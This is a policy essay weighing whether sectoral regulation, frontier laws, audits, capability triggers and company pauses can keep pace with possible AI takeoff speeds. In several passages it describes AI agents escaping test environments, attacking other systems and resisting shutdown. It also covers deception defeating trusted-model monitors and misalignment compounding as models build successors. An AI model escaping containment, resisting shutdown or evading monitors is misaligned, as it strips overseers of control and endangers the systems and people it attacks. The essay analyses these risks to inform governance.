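In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls while today's AI spreads, research speeds up with people still directing it, or AI builds its own successors. The same three problems can test sectoral governance in each:

- Economic: firms stop hiring beginners for office work. Labour departments would have to adapt unemployment insurance and training.
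- Misuse: criminals use AI to find flaws in hospital software and break in. A health regulator could require hospitals to install security fixes quickly.
- Loss of control: an unreleased AI agent gets out of a company's test environment, attacks other computers and resists being shut down. No sectoral agency supervises the test. If the agent attacked a bank, the banking regulator would find out afterwards.

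### If progress stalls while present AI spreads

Anthropic gives several reasons why progress might stall. Good research judgement might not come from larger models and more data, in which case developers would need a new idea as important as the transformer. Chip factories and power grids might not expand fast enough, or a shock might cut the supply of chips. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because none of its measures had begun to level off, but says a stall would give governments the most time.

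Sectoral rules would probably come in time to help entry-level workers. Firms would keep changing their hiring for years as they learned to use existing models, but labour departments would be dealing with a known technology. They could collect two or three years of employment data, try a training scheme in one region and drop it if it failed.

Hospitals would be exposed at first. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in its first weeks on Project Glasswing. At their May to November 2026 pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 unpatched reports, even if no new ones came in. Some of those reports are false alarms, so the actual backlog is smaller. Criminals could get comparable open models within months, long before a law that needs 40 months could take effect. But their models would then stop improving,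 and defenders would gradually catch up.

A stall would also make loss of control easier to prevent. Companies could study the same few generations of agents for years, and a safeguard that worked on them would not become obsolete with the next model. Sectoral agencies would still have no role in testing the agents, but they might not need one.

### If research speeds up under human direction

Anthropic thinks the evidence points to a future in which people choose the research directions and judge the results, while AI does most of the work in between. A company of 100 people might then do what 10,000 or even 100,000 do now. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) similarly forecast that automation would raise each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands.

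Suppose this halved the doubling time to 1.8 months. A nine-month law would then span five doublings, or 32-fold growth.

Most employers would still have to reorganise before they could do without beginners, so labour departments would probably have time to respond to changes at the average firm, though they could be too late for particular occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that safety regulators could not intervene in time if adoption were rapid enough, and they treat the adoption rate of new applications as a key measure. When they wrote in 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in high-stakes work. Unemployment insurance has the advantage of already existing, and it pays people who lose their jobs whatever the cause, but it usually does little for people who were never hired.

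A new hospital rule would come too late for the first attacks, because criminals would get several generations of better models while officials wrote it. A rule already in force, such as one requiring hospitals to install critical fixes within a week, would do better. It would be as useful against next year's models as against this year's, provided that maintainers can produce the fixes. A regulator for one sector would struggle with governments that use AI to watch whole populations, or with propaganda tailored to each individual, both of which also worry Anthropic.

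In the escaped-agent case, human direction helps because somebody at the company still reads the results and might notice something odd. But Anthropic's staff already produce code faster than they can review it, and each person would supervise more and more agents. Sectoral agencies would learn of a problem only if the company told them or the agent damaged something in their sector.

### If AI builds its own successors

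In this future, Anthropic expects computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods to determine how fast AI develops. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months.

Much of society would still move at its old speed. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution. Sectoral rules for medicines and elections might therefore hold up well for a while. The prospects for office workers are worse. Labour policy relies on people moving to new tasks when machines take over old ones, and both teams in the Asterisk essay agree that strong AGI would be better than people at switching to new tasks. Retraining would then help little, though slow adoption could still delay the job losses.

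Hospitals would have to rely on the defences they had when the takeoff began, plus whatever AI could add quickly. If the takeoff lasts 12 months and legislators start work on loss of control on its first day, a law that needs 40 months to take effect will arrive 28 months after the takeoff ends. A law that needs nine months will take effect with three months left, assuming the company has told legislators what is happening.

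| Future | Beginners lose office jobs | Criminals attack hospitals | Unreleased agent escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | In time | Late at first, then defenders catch up | No sectoral rule applies, but companies have years to improve safeguards |
| Research speeds up under human direction | Mostly in time; late for some occupations | Late, unless a suitable rule already exists | No sectoral rule applies; detection depends on the company |
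| AI builds its successors | Probably late, though slow adoption buys some time | Late | Too late for any rule not already in force |

Sectoral governance is therefore enough for most economic problems in two of the three futures. It can handle misuse only if agencies have prepared, and it doesn't cover an unreleased agent in any of the three.

### Who regulates a model before release

If a company uses an unreleased model only to write its own code and run its own experiments, no sectoral agency has a case to examine. Critics of a purely sectoral approach think this period without a regulator could be the most dangerous.

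*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal use can be riskier than a public release. Companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. An internal agent may also be able to read and change company code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers.

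Legislators have begun to fill the gap by regulating frontier AI. Kwon and Casper examined three laws and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress.

| Law or bill | Does it reach internal use? | What the authorities get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | The company's safety framework and reports of serious incidents; a detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market | The company decides which changes to a model are big enough to require a new assessment |
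| California's SB 53 | Yes | Quarterly summaries of internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Nobody independent checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers | Nobody independent checks the summaries, and whistleblowers get no protection |
| US federal bill | Enforcement begins only when a company releases the system | Code, data and model weights on request | Officials must already know which company to ask |

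Some laws now regulate frontier development, but they are limited. California and New York use the word "extensively" to decide which internal use counts but don't define it. The AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, which might include a model built only to do AI research.

These laws also assume that a model changes little between reports. If the horizon of a company's best model doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 80 percent in the three months between quarterly summaries, and tenfold between annual reviews of the company's safety framework. In other dangerous industries, officials can see much more before the public is exposed. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial plans before testing begins.

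### The reply that risk comes mainly from deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to focus on how people use AI, with exceptions such as requiring developers to be transparent. One of their reasons is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

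Narayanan and Kapoor find support in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after lax safety practices. They believe that safety helped to cause commercial success, partly because regulators could revoke a licence.

But those cars drove on public streets, where anyone could see a crash and connect it to the company. Internal AI agents run without a licence that regulators could revoke, and outsiders may never hear of a near miss. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport with social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow to act. Internal use is closer to social media in this respect.

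The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that even after release, AI isn't reliably moved from minor to important work in gradual steps. Armed forces already use AI widely, and many people let it answer their messages unsupervised. She also thinks the race to build superintelligence rewards companies for tolerating errors.

The 2026 escapes from test environments are better evidence against this reply. METR investigated how agents behaved in one hacking incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an investigation can help prevent the next incident, but it starts after the damage. Most economic harm and much misuse will still arise in deployment, so this reply supports sectoral rules for those problems, but it doesn't justify leaving development to the companies.

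### The reply that people can withhold power from AI

Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as a sequence of three steps. AI becomes more capable, its capability gives it power over its surroundings, and it uses that power against people's interests. Alignment researchers mostly work on the last step, trying to give powerful AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by keeping capable AI from getting dangerous amounts of power. They recommend restricting access, building in automatic cut-offs, and making an AI's actions reversible.

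Both teams in the Asterisk essay agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. But automating AI research means handing over much of a technology company's most important work. An agent that cannot start a training run is safer but less useful as a researcher. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be constantly tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, but expect the added risk to hold them back.

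So far, AI companies seem to be giving in to the temptation. Anthropic says its agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In May 2026, Narayanan and colleagues criticised Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, because the prompt ran to thousands of lines and Google released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

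People clearly can withhold power from AI, but whether a company will do so while its rivals move faster depends on its incentives. A rule that limits what internal agents may do could change those incentives. The normal-technology view therefore contains a good argument for some frontier regulation, although "AI as Normal Technology" favors regulating use.

### The reply that control does not depend on alignment alone

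If a company's model has aims that its developers did not intend, the company can still limit the damage by inspecting the model's internal workings and having a more trusted AI check what it does. Hospitals and banks can also strengthen their own systems, which helps against both criminals and escaped AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an important engineering problem and expect better AI to improve the detection of deception too.

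Both teams told Asterisk that alignment remains unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the last or only defence, but the AI Futures Project disputes how long other controls will work. It compares a hostile superintelligence to a national intelligence service. A good password stops most criminals, but a spy agency facing a foreign rival also has to make sure its staff are loyal, because no security system can protect it from enough disloyal insiders.

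Faster progress makes the problem harder. If the trusted model is six months older than the model it checks, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the newer model's horizon is about three times as long. With a doubling time of one month, it is 64 times as long. Companies could use newer checkers, but they would have had less time to find out whether to trust them. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

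Persuasion matters too, since a person can be the weakest part of a control system. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests, which would make control easier. Oliviahelens says the evidence already contradicts them, citing a 2025 study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. But a person loses nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, so the study doesn't show that an AI could talk an engineer into giving it access that might get the engineer fired.

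That companies detected the 2026 escapes says little about agents that are much better at hiding.

Slow adoption does not make these safety replies any stronger either. In its guide to the thesis, AI as Normal Technology explains that the economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so someone can accept one set and reject the other. Thompson and oliviahelens both do roughly that, since they expect or observe slow labour-market change but still consider AI unusually dangerous.

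### Common errors in comparing the speeds

1. Treating continuous progress as slow. The AI Futures Project recalls the argument over COVID-19 in early March 2020. Some people extended the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. Others trusted that the world seldom changes quickly, and they were wrong even though the virus spread continuously. The opposite mistake is to assume that an exponential trend will never bend.
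2. Treating fast research as fast social change. If a laboratory produced ten promising drugs in a month, each would still need trials. The reverse inference, from slow hospitals to slow laboratories, fails as well.
3. Using one delay for every harm. Slow adoption delays changes to jobs but not attacks, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts. If an official applied the jobs forecast to cyberattacks, hospitals would prepare years too late.
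4. Assuming that institutions cannot speed up. SB 53 and the PHP fixes were quick, and American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. But SB 53 and the PHP fixes both followed earlier failures, so they are a poor guide to the average.

### Which estimate changes the verdict most

The growth rate matters less than the attention it gets would suggest. In the example of an attack that needs a 150-hour horizon, the 40-month law was 31 months late at one doubling time and 23 months late at the other.

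The conclusion about the economy depends largely on how fast AI is adopted, but only a very different speed would change it. For AI to save 10 percent of American work hours by April 2030, the share of hours saved would have to grow by nearly 60 percent a year, compared with about a third recently. That is possible, but labour departments would see the acceleration in the quarterly figures before the share reached 10 percent.

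Whether sectoral governance is enough depends most on whether automated AI research keeps speeding itself up. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't consider this decisive, accept that recursive self-improvement would count against their thesis. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one participant called AI's contribution to its own development the most important part of the AI 2027 forecast, and noted that it had reached only 17 percent of the level predicted for that point. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Because such estimates can change so much so quickly, they are a weak basis for assuming either outcome.

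In both feedback loops worked out earlier, the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes three months. If legislators start a 40-month law on the day automation is complete and the loop fades, efficiency doubles almost seven times before they finish, with each doubling taking longer than the last. If the loop accelerates instead, it reaches physical limits within about 23 months, well over a year before the law takes effect.

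If a law took nine months to pass, about two and a half doublings would occur in that time in the fading loop and three and a half in the accelerating one. Legislators who can act that quickly have much less need to know which loop they are in.

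## Choosing rules while takeoff speed is uncertain

Legislators will probably have to choose rules before anyone knows whether automated AI research keeps speeding itself up. Strict rules designed for a takeoff of months could prove unnecessary, and meanwhile they would delay useful products and put a few officials and companies in charge of a technology that everyone uses. Light rules designed for a takeoff of decades could leave nobody able to step in when a company loses control of its systems.

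### What each mistake costs

A simple formula helps to compare the two mistakes. A strict rule is worth having if

p × e × L > C

A rule is worthwhile if the damage it is expected to prevent is greater than its burden, which people bear whether or not the danger is real. The expected prevention is the probability of serious damage without the rule, multiplied by the size of that damage and the share of it that the rule would prevent. Suppose the damage would be 20 times as large as the burden. A rule that prevents half of the damage is then worthwhile if the probability of damage is above 10 percent. A rule that prevents only a tenth of it needs a probability above 50 percent.

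Forecasts of takeoff speed therefore can't determine on their own which rules are justified. Ege Erdil's 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 would justify the first rule. It would not justify the second, even if every such explosion caused the damage. People who disagree about how likely a rapid takeoff is can still agree to support a cheap rule that works and reject an expensive one that doesn't.

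The formula leaves out whether people can correct a mistake later. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty, or write it to expire after two years, but it cannot reverse a loss of control. This is a good reason to act early. But strict rules can also be hard to reverse. If only three companies can afford a licence, all three have a reason to defend the licensing system.

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes examples of both outcomes from American history. The federal government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But the country accepted the expanded surveillance powers that the FBI gained after terrorists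 began using dynamite.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay in reply to Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks may justify "extraordinary" government action. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before the harm has occurred.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government restricts a company because criminals might misuse its product.
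- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention doesn't need all three marks to count as extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, but governments could at least partly enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the basic techniques are widely known. A government serious about stopping the spread would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and limit even paid access to companies' services. They ask supporters to specify where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict researchers from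 moving abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan expect government power to expand permanently, because the next powerful digital technology would raise the same questions.

They also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If cheaper training breaks it, a country that has neglected its other defences suffers more. They think nonproliferation has a small e and a large C in the formula.

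This is a strong argument against trying to stop the spread of AI permanently, but Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every restriction. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. A legislature can also narrow a bad proposal. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised publishing any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

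### A system lost inside its developer

Resilience works well against criminals who misuse a released model, because hospitals, banks and laboratories can strengthen their defences. It does much less if a company loses control of a system it uses for its own research. A hospital's defences might keep out an escaped agent, but they cannot stop one that stays inside the company and alters how its successor is trained.

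Nonproliferation doesn't address that danger either, since the model hasn't spread anywhere. Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to nonproliferation therefore carry little weight against rules on how developers use their own models. Such rules also do fairly well on the three marks.

| Possible measure | Precautionary? | Restricts people not responsible for the harm? | Bypasses the legislature? |
|---|---|---|---|
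| Law requiring developers to report escaped agents | No, since agents have already escaped | No | No |
| Law limiting what a developer's internal agents may do unsupervised | Partly | No | No |
| Law requiring a licence for every model release | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Emergency order against open-weight models | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

A supporter of the normal-technology view could accept the first two measures and still argue against the others. The second would still burden companies, because an agent that needs permission for each training run does research more slowly.

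### Measures that both sides accept

The least burdensome measures, such as the transparency rules and audits that both sides support, produce information. This information may be the only warning governments get of a fast takeoff, and it will show that stricter rules are unnecessary if takeoff is slow.

An audit's value depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR had far more data for its later study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Brinsa notes that METR kept sole control of its conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Anthropic agreed to both sets of terms voluntarily. A law could give every auditor access to records and the right to publish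 conclusions without permission, and require auditors to say what is missing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to go further with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with some, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

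Protecting whistleblowers is another low-burden measure, and it is useful because employees may learn of a problem before any evaluator does. Anthropic (2026) publishes an internal policy for reporting violations of its safety rules, which also covers retaliation. A statute would be more reliable because a company can rewrite its own policy, but New York's RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers.

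Governments also need people who can interpret what companies disclose. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators, but not competitors, the redacted evidence. But even researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret that evidence, so a committee without technical staff would gain little from it. A permanent expert office could receive such data in confidence and compare it across companies.

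Finally, a public record of research automation would help everyone to judge takeoff speed. It could include these figures for each company:

- the date on which each model became available to most employees, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful facts in METR's study
- the scores of unreleased models on a fixed index
- the share of research tasks that agents complete without help
- the division of computing power between capabilities and safety.

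None of these measures stops anyone by itself, so an audit that finds a dangerous model helps only if someone has the power to act on the finding soon afterwards.

### Using the months before a capability spreads

A dangerous capability usually appears first in one or two expensive models and reaches everyone else later. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should use it to prepare for the capability's spread, because they cannot prevent that spread indefinitely. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, she treats a delay as useful only if people build defences during it.

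For software flaws, the buffer would start when a leading company finds that its model can discover them, and end when attackers can run a comparable open-weight model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an attempt to use such a buffer. Between May and November 2026, maintainers patched about three of the reported flaws a day. At that pace, they would patch roughly 590 in six months, about an eighth of the November backlog. Defenders therefore have to begin with the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used programs, and spend some of the time hiring people who can make repairs. For biological risks, defenders could use the buffer to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders.

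Faster progress can shorten the buffer. Suppose the developers of open models are six months behind the leading companies at their present pace. If AI then doubles their pace of research, they will match the leaders' current capabilities in three months. If AI speeds up only the leading companies, the buffer stays at six months for today's capabilities and grows for later ones. Governments cannot count on AI speeding up only the leaders, because open-weight developers can use AI to do research too.

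Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying a release. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause helps against misuse but not against loss of control, because the company's own staff can still use the model.

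### Triggers and Anthropic's threshold

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a stricter rule or safeguard into force. Triggers appeal to people who disagree about takeoff speed. If progress stays slow, the strict rule never applies and imposes almost no burden. If progress accelerates, the rule is already written, so legislators don't have to start a bill that could take 40 months.

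Anthropic has such a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. As Cotra summarises it, a company that "observes or expects" two things has met the threshold:

1. Overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from the time before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

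*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that the acceleration must seem likely to increase further if the trend continues, and that the policy refers to the pace of progress, which is different from a doubling of researchers' productivity. The paper also notes that a company can meet the threshold with a single model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, but Anthropic says its Mythos 5.2 model does not seem close to that.

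Within about three months in 2026, well-informed people reached several different verdicts on whether Anthropic had met its own threshold.

| Date | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research has accelerated, but by less than a factor of two |
| November 2 | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed it |
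| November 6 | Cotra | The company appears to have crossed it already |
| November 9 | Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic's second amended prospectus | The company has met it, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expects to build |

Some of these verdicts are compatible. The November 9 report is about one model, while the next day's filing is about the company's whole course. METR's "plausibly" is also weaker than it sounds, because most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

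### Why the verdicts differed

Part of the problem is that estimates of Anthropic's speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so the data alone cannot show whether it is above or below two.

The baseline matters as much as the method. According to Zinner, the policy compares the current pace with two baselines, the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much and the pace Anthropic would expect today without AI's help. On METR's central figures, the current pace is twice the first baseline, but without AI it would be only 1.2 times that baseline, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's pace has therefore doubled relative to the first baseline but not the second. Cotra's reading fits the first comparison better.

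Redactions make the dispute harder to resolve. The November 10 verdict rests partly on what Anthropic expects from future models, but Anthropic had METR remove forecasts for those models, along with other evidence, from its assessment. The filing also omits the models' names, the acceleration expected from them and the date. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

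Allowing a company to use forecasts is still sensible. A benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a trigger that waits for the trend will be late. Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it had already noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts of this speed-up have been poor. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

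Anthropic also wrote the threshold, collects most of the data, announces whether the threshold has been crossed and can change its wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report, and three versions of the whole policy took effect between April 29 and July 8. Revisions can be improvements. When METR reviewed the February report, it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of low risk, partly because the argument did not cover the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which the present threshold does cover. However, Anthropic can also raise the threshold when it gets close to crossing it.

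A developer has an incentive to find low risk in a safety report, because that finding supports further development, but it can be sued for leaving a risk out of a share prospectus. This may help explain why the strongest statement appeared in a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement of the statement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The most serious weakness is that the company can meet the threshold without having to stop work. On November 10 Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy describes plans to record critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also describes more security research, systematic alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports. These are useful safeguards, but none of them requires the company to slow down. The policy makes more demanding recommendations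 for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

### Writing a better trigger

A better trigger would use several measures, because any one of them can be wrong. Suppose there are three with independent errors, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real acceleration.

| The trigger takes effect when | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real acceleration |
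|---|---|---|
| Any one measure crosses its limit | 27% | 99% |
| Any two do | 3% | 90% |
| All three do | 0.1% | 51% |

Two out of three measures is a good compromise. Many AI indexes include the same coding tests, so their errors would overlap in practice. At least one measure should therefore be of a different kind, such as the share of real research tasks that agents complete alone.

The trigger also has to take effect early enough. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and is essential once research goes four times as fast as before. If the speed-up doubles every six months, work on the safeguard has to begin by the time research goes twice as fast. Legislators can attach light duties, such as monthly reporting, to a lower level of speed-up and keep heavier ones for a higher level, so that a false alarm at the lower level would do little harm.

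Under one possible legal trigger, an outside evaluator would compare each company's best internal model with the one it had six months earlier. If the gain on two of three named measures was at least as large as the company's average yearly gain between 2023 and 2025, the company would have to tell the regulator within a week. It also could not use its newest model for AI research. This restriction would end when the model passed the evaluator's tests or after 90 days, unless the regulator renewed it and gave reasons.

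This version fixes the baseline, takes the verdict away from the company, and specifies a consequence and an end date. It would still need a way to include forecasts. Companies could file them confidentially with the evaluator, who could later check their accuracy and give more weight to forecasts from companies with a good record.

The trigger would also need rules against gaming. A company could avoid setting it off by not running the named tests or by splitting one large improvement between two periods. The evaluator should therefore run the tests itself, on dates the company does not choose.

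### Pauses by single companies

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can stop part of its own work. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It used the time to strengthen containment, and training now runs without live internet access.

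But restricting one model may do little to slow a company down. OpenAI found that other work absorbed about 85 percent of the computing power freed by the restriction. If the restricted model had been using 40 percent of the company's research computing, total use would have fallen by only 6 percent. This wouldn't matter if OpenAI paused the model to fix a flaw in its containment, since other teams could safely carry on. But a government that wanted to slow AI progress would have to limit the other work too.

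Anthropic's leaders called repeatedly for slower AI development in 2026. In June, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, head of the company's research institute, asked for a mechanism that would let companies and governments slow or pause development together (Quartz, 2026). In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In an October roadmap, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

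Amodei published his second essay on November 30, along with commitments from Anthropic. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

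In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the only safe choice is to stop. He had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is a more accurate figure. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

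Even these totals overstate the slowdown, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. Researchers then lose only 1.4 days of progress at the new pace by waiting 14 days, and nine by waiting 90. If the new model instead raised the multiple from two to four, they would lose seven days and 45 days. The waiting period therefore has little effect unless each model is far better than the last, which is the situation it is meant for. It also gives evaluators time to test a model before it helps build the next one, though 14 days is very little for that.

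The six-week delay in pretraining is probably the larger sacrifice. How much safety it adds depends on takeoff speed. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30 percent in six weeks, but if they double every month, they grow by about 160 percent.

In June, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted Anthropic's sincerity. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead." The November commitments are some evidence against this, since delaying a model costs money. But they are voluntary, and the company calls the waiting period an experiment.

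Amodei opposes a complete stop. He considers it infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He also believes that careful companies can make AI safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. The belief is the main point on which Amodei and Häggström disagree, because slowing down makes sense only if the extra time is enough to make AI safe.

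### What a joint slowdown needs

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. If its nearest rival is three months behind and keeps working at the same pace, a three-month pause erases its lead. In June Anthropic therefore supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026).

It was loosely modelled on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. In the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and each sent inspectors to count the other's missiles and watch them being destroyed. AI is harder to inspect. Officials can find a large data centre by its size and its demand for electricity, but they can't tell from outside whether it is training a new model, running experiments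 or answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do all three.

A joint slowdown would therefore need at least four things:

1. A limit on something measurable. Computing power used for training and experiments is a better choice than capability, which has no agreed scale.
2. Every company close enough to catch up. A two-month slowdown could leave out a developer that is a year behind, but a two-year one could not.
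3. Inspectors who can check what the chips are doing. OpenAI's 85 percent shows how easily computing power moves to other projects, so the inspectors would have to see how a company divides all of its computing.
4. A plan for the time gained and a condition for ending the slowdown. Without a plan, companies could stockpile ideas and chips and then advance faster than before.

Amodei proposes to begin with democratic governments and their companies, while the United States seeks safety cooperation with China and keeps its controls on chip exports. The two countries have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier to set up than inspections because neither side has to reveal what is running in its data centres. The export controls could keep rivals further behind, which would allow a longer slowdown without their participation, but the controls could also make China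 less willing to join one.

### The takeoff speeds that current proposals assume

Legislators rarely state how fast they expect AI to develop, but one can infer an expectation from what they ask for and when. The table compares the two state laws with a bill before the US Congress, a draft that Anthropic circulated there, Amodei's principles, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

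| Law or proposal | Main provisions | How long takeoff must last for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, quarterly summaries of internal use | Years, so that officials can learn from the reports and then pass stricter rules |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Access to code, data and model weights; enforcement starts at release | Years, with no serious danger before release |
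| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation; the government can block a model if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Long enough to prove the danger in court before it causes harm |
| Amodei's five principles | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a wait before new models help to build others, a governed pace of progress | Months, provided that the rules are already in force |
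| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Years, since it contains no deadlines or common risk limits |

The Paris Call requires the least of its members. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it, according to The Next Web, so in its present form it could not support a joint slowdown. Its shared alerts could still help in a rapid takeoff if members sent them within hours.

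Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would probably fail in the situation that the company's prospectus described a few weeks later. The company decided it had met its threshold largely because of what it expected from future models. A government lawyer would struggle to persuade a judge that a forecast amounts to an imminent catastrophe, especially if the company had redacted the supporting data. Amodei's principles would not require such proof, because the waiting period would apply to every frontier model.

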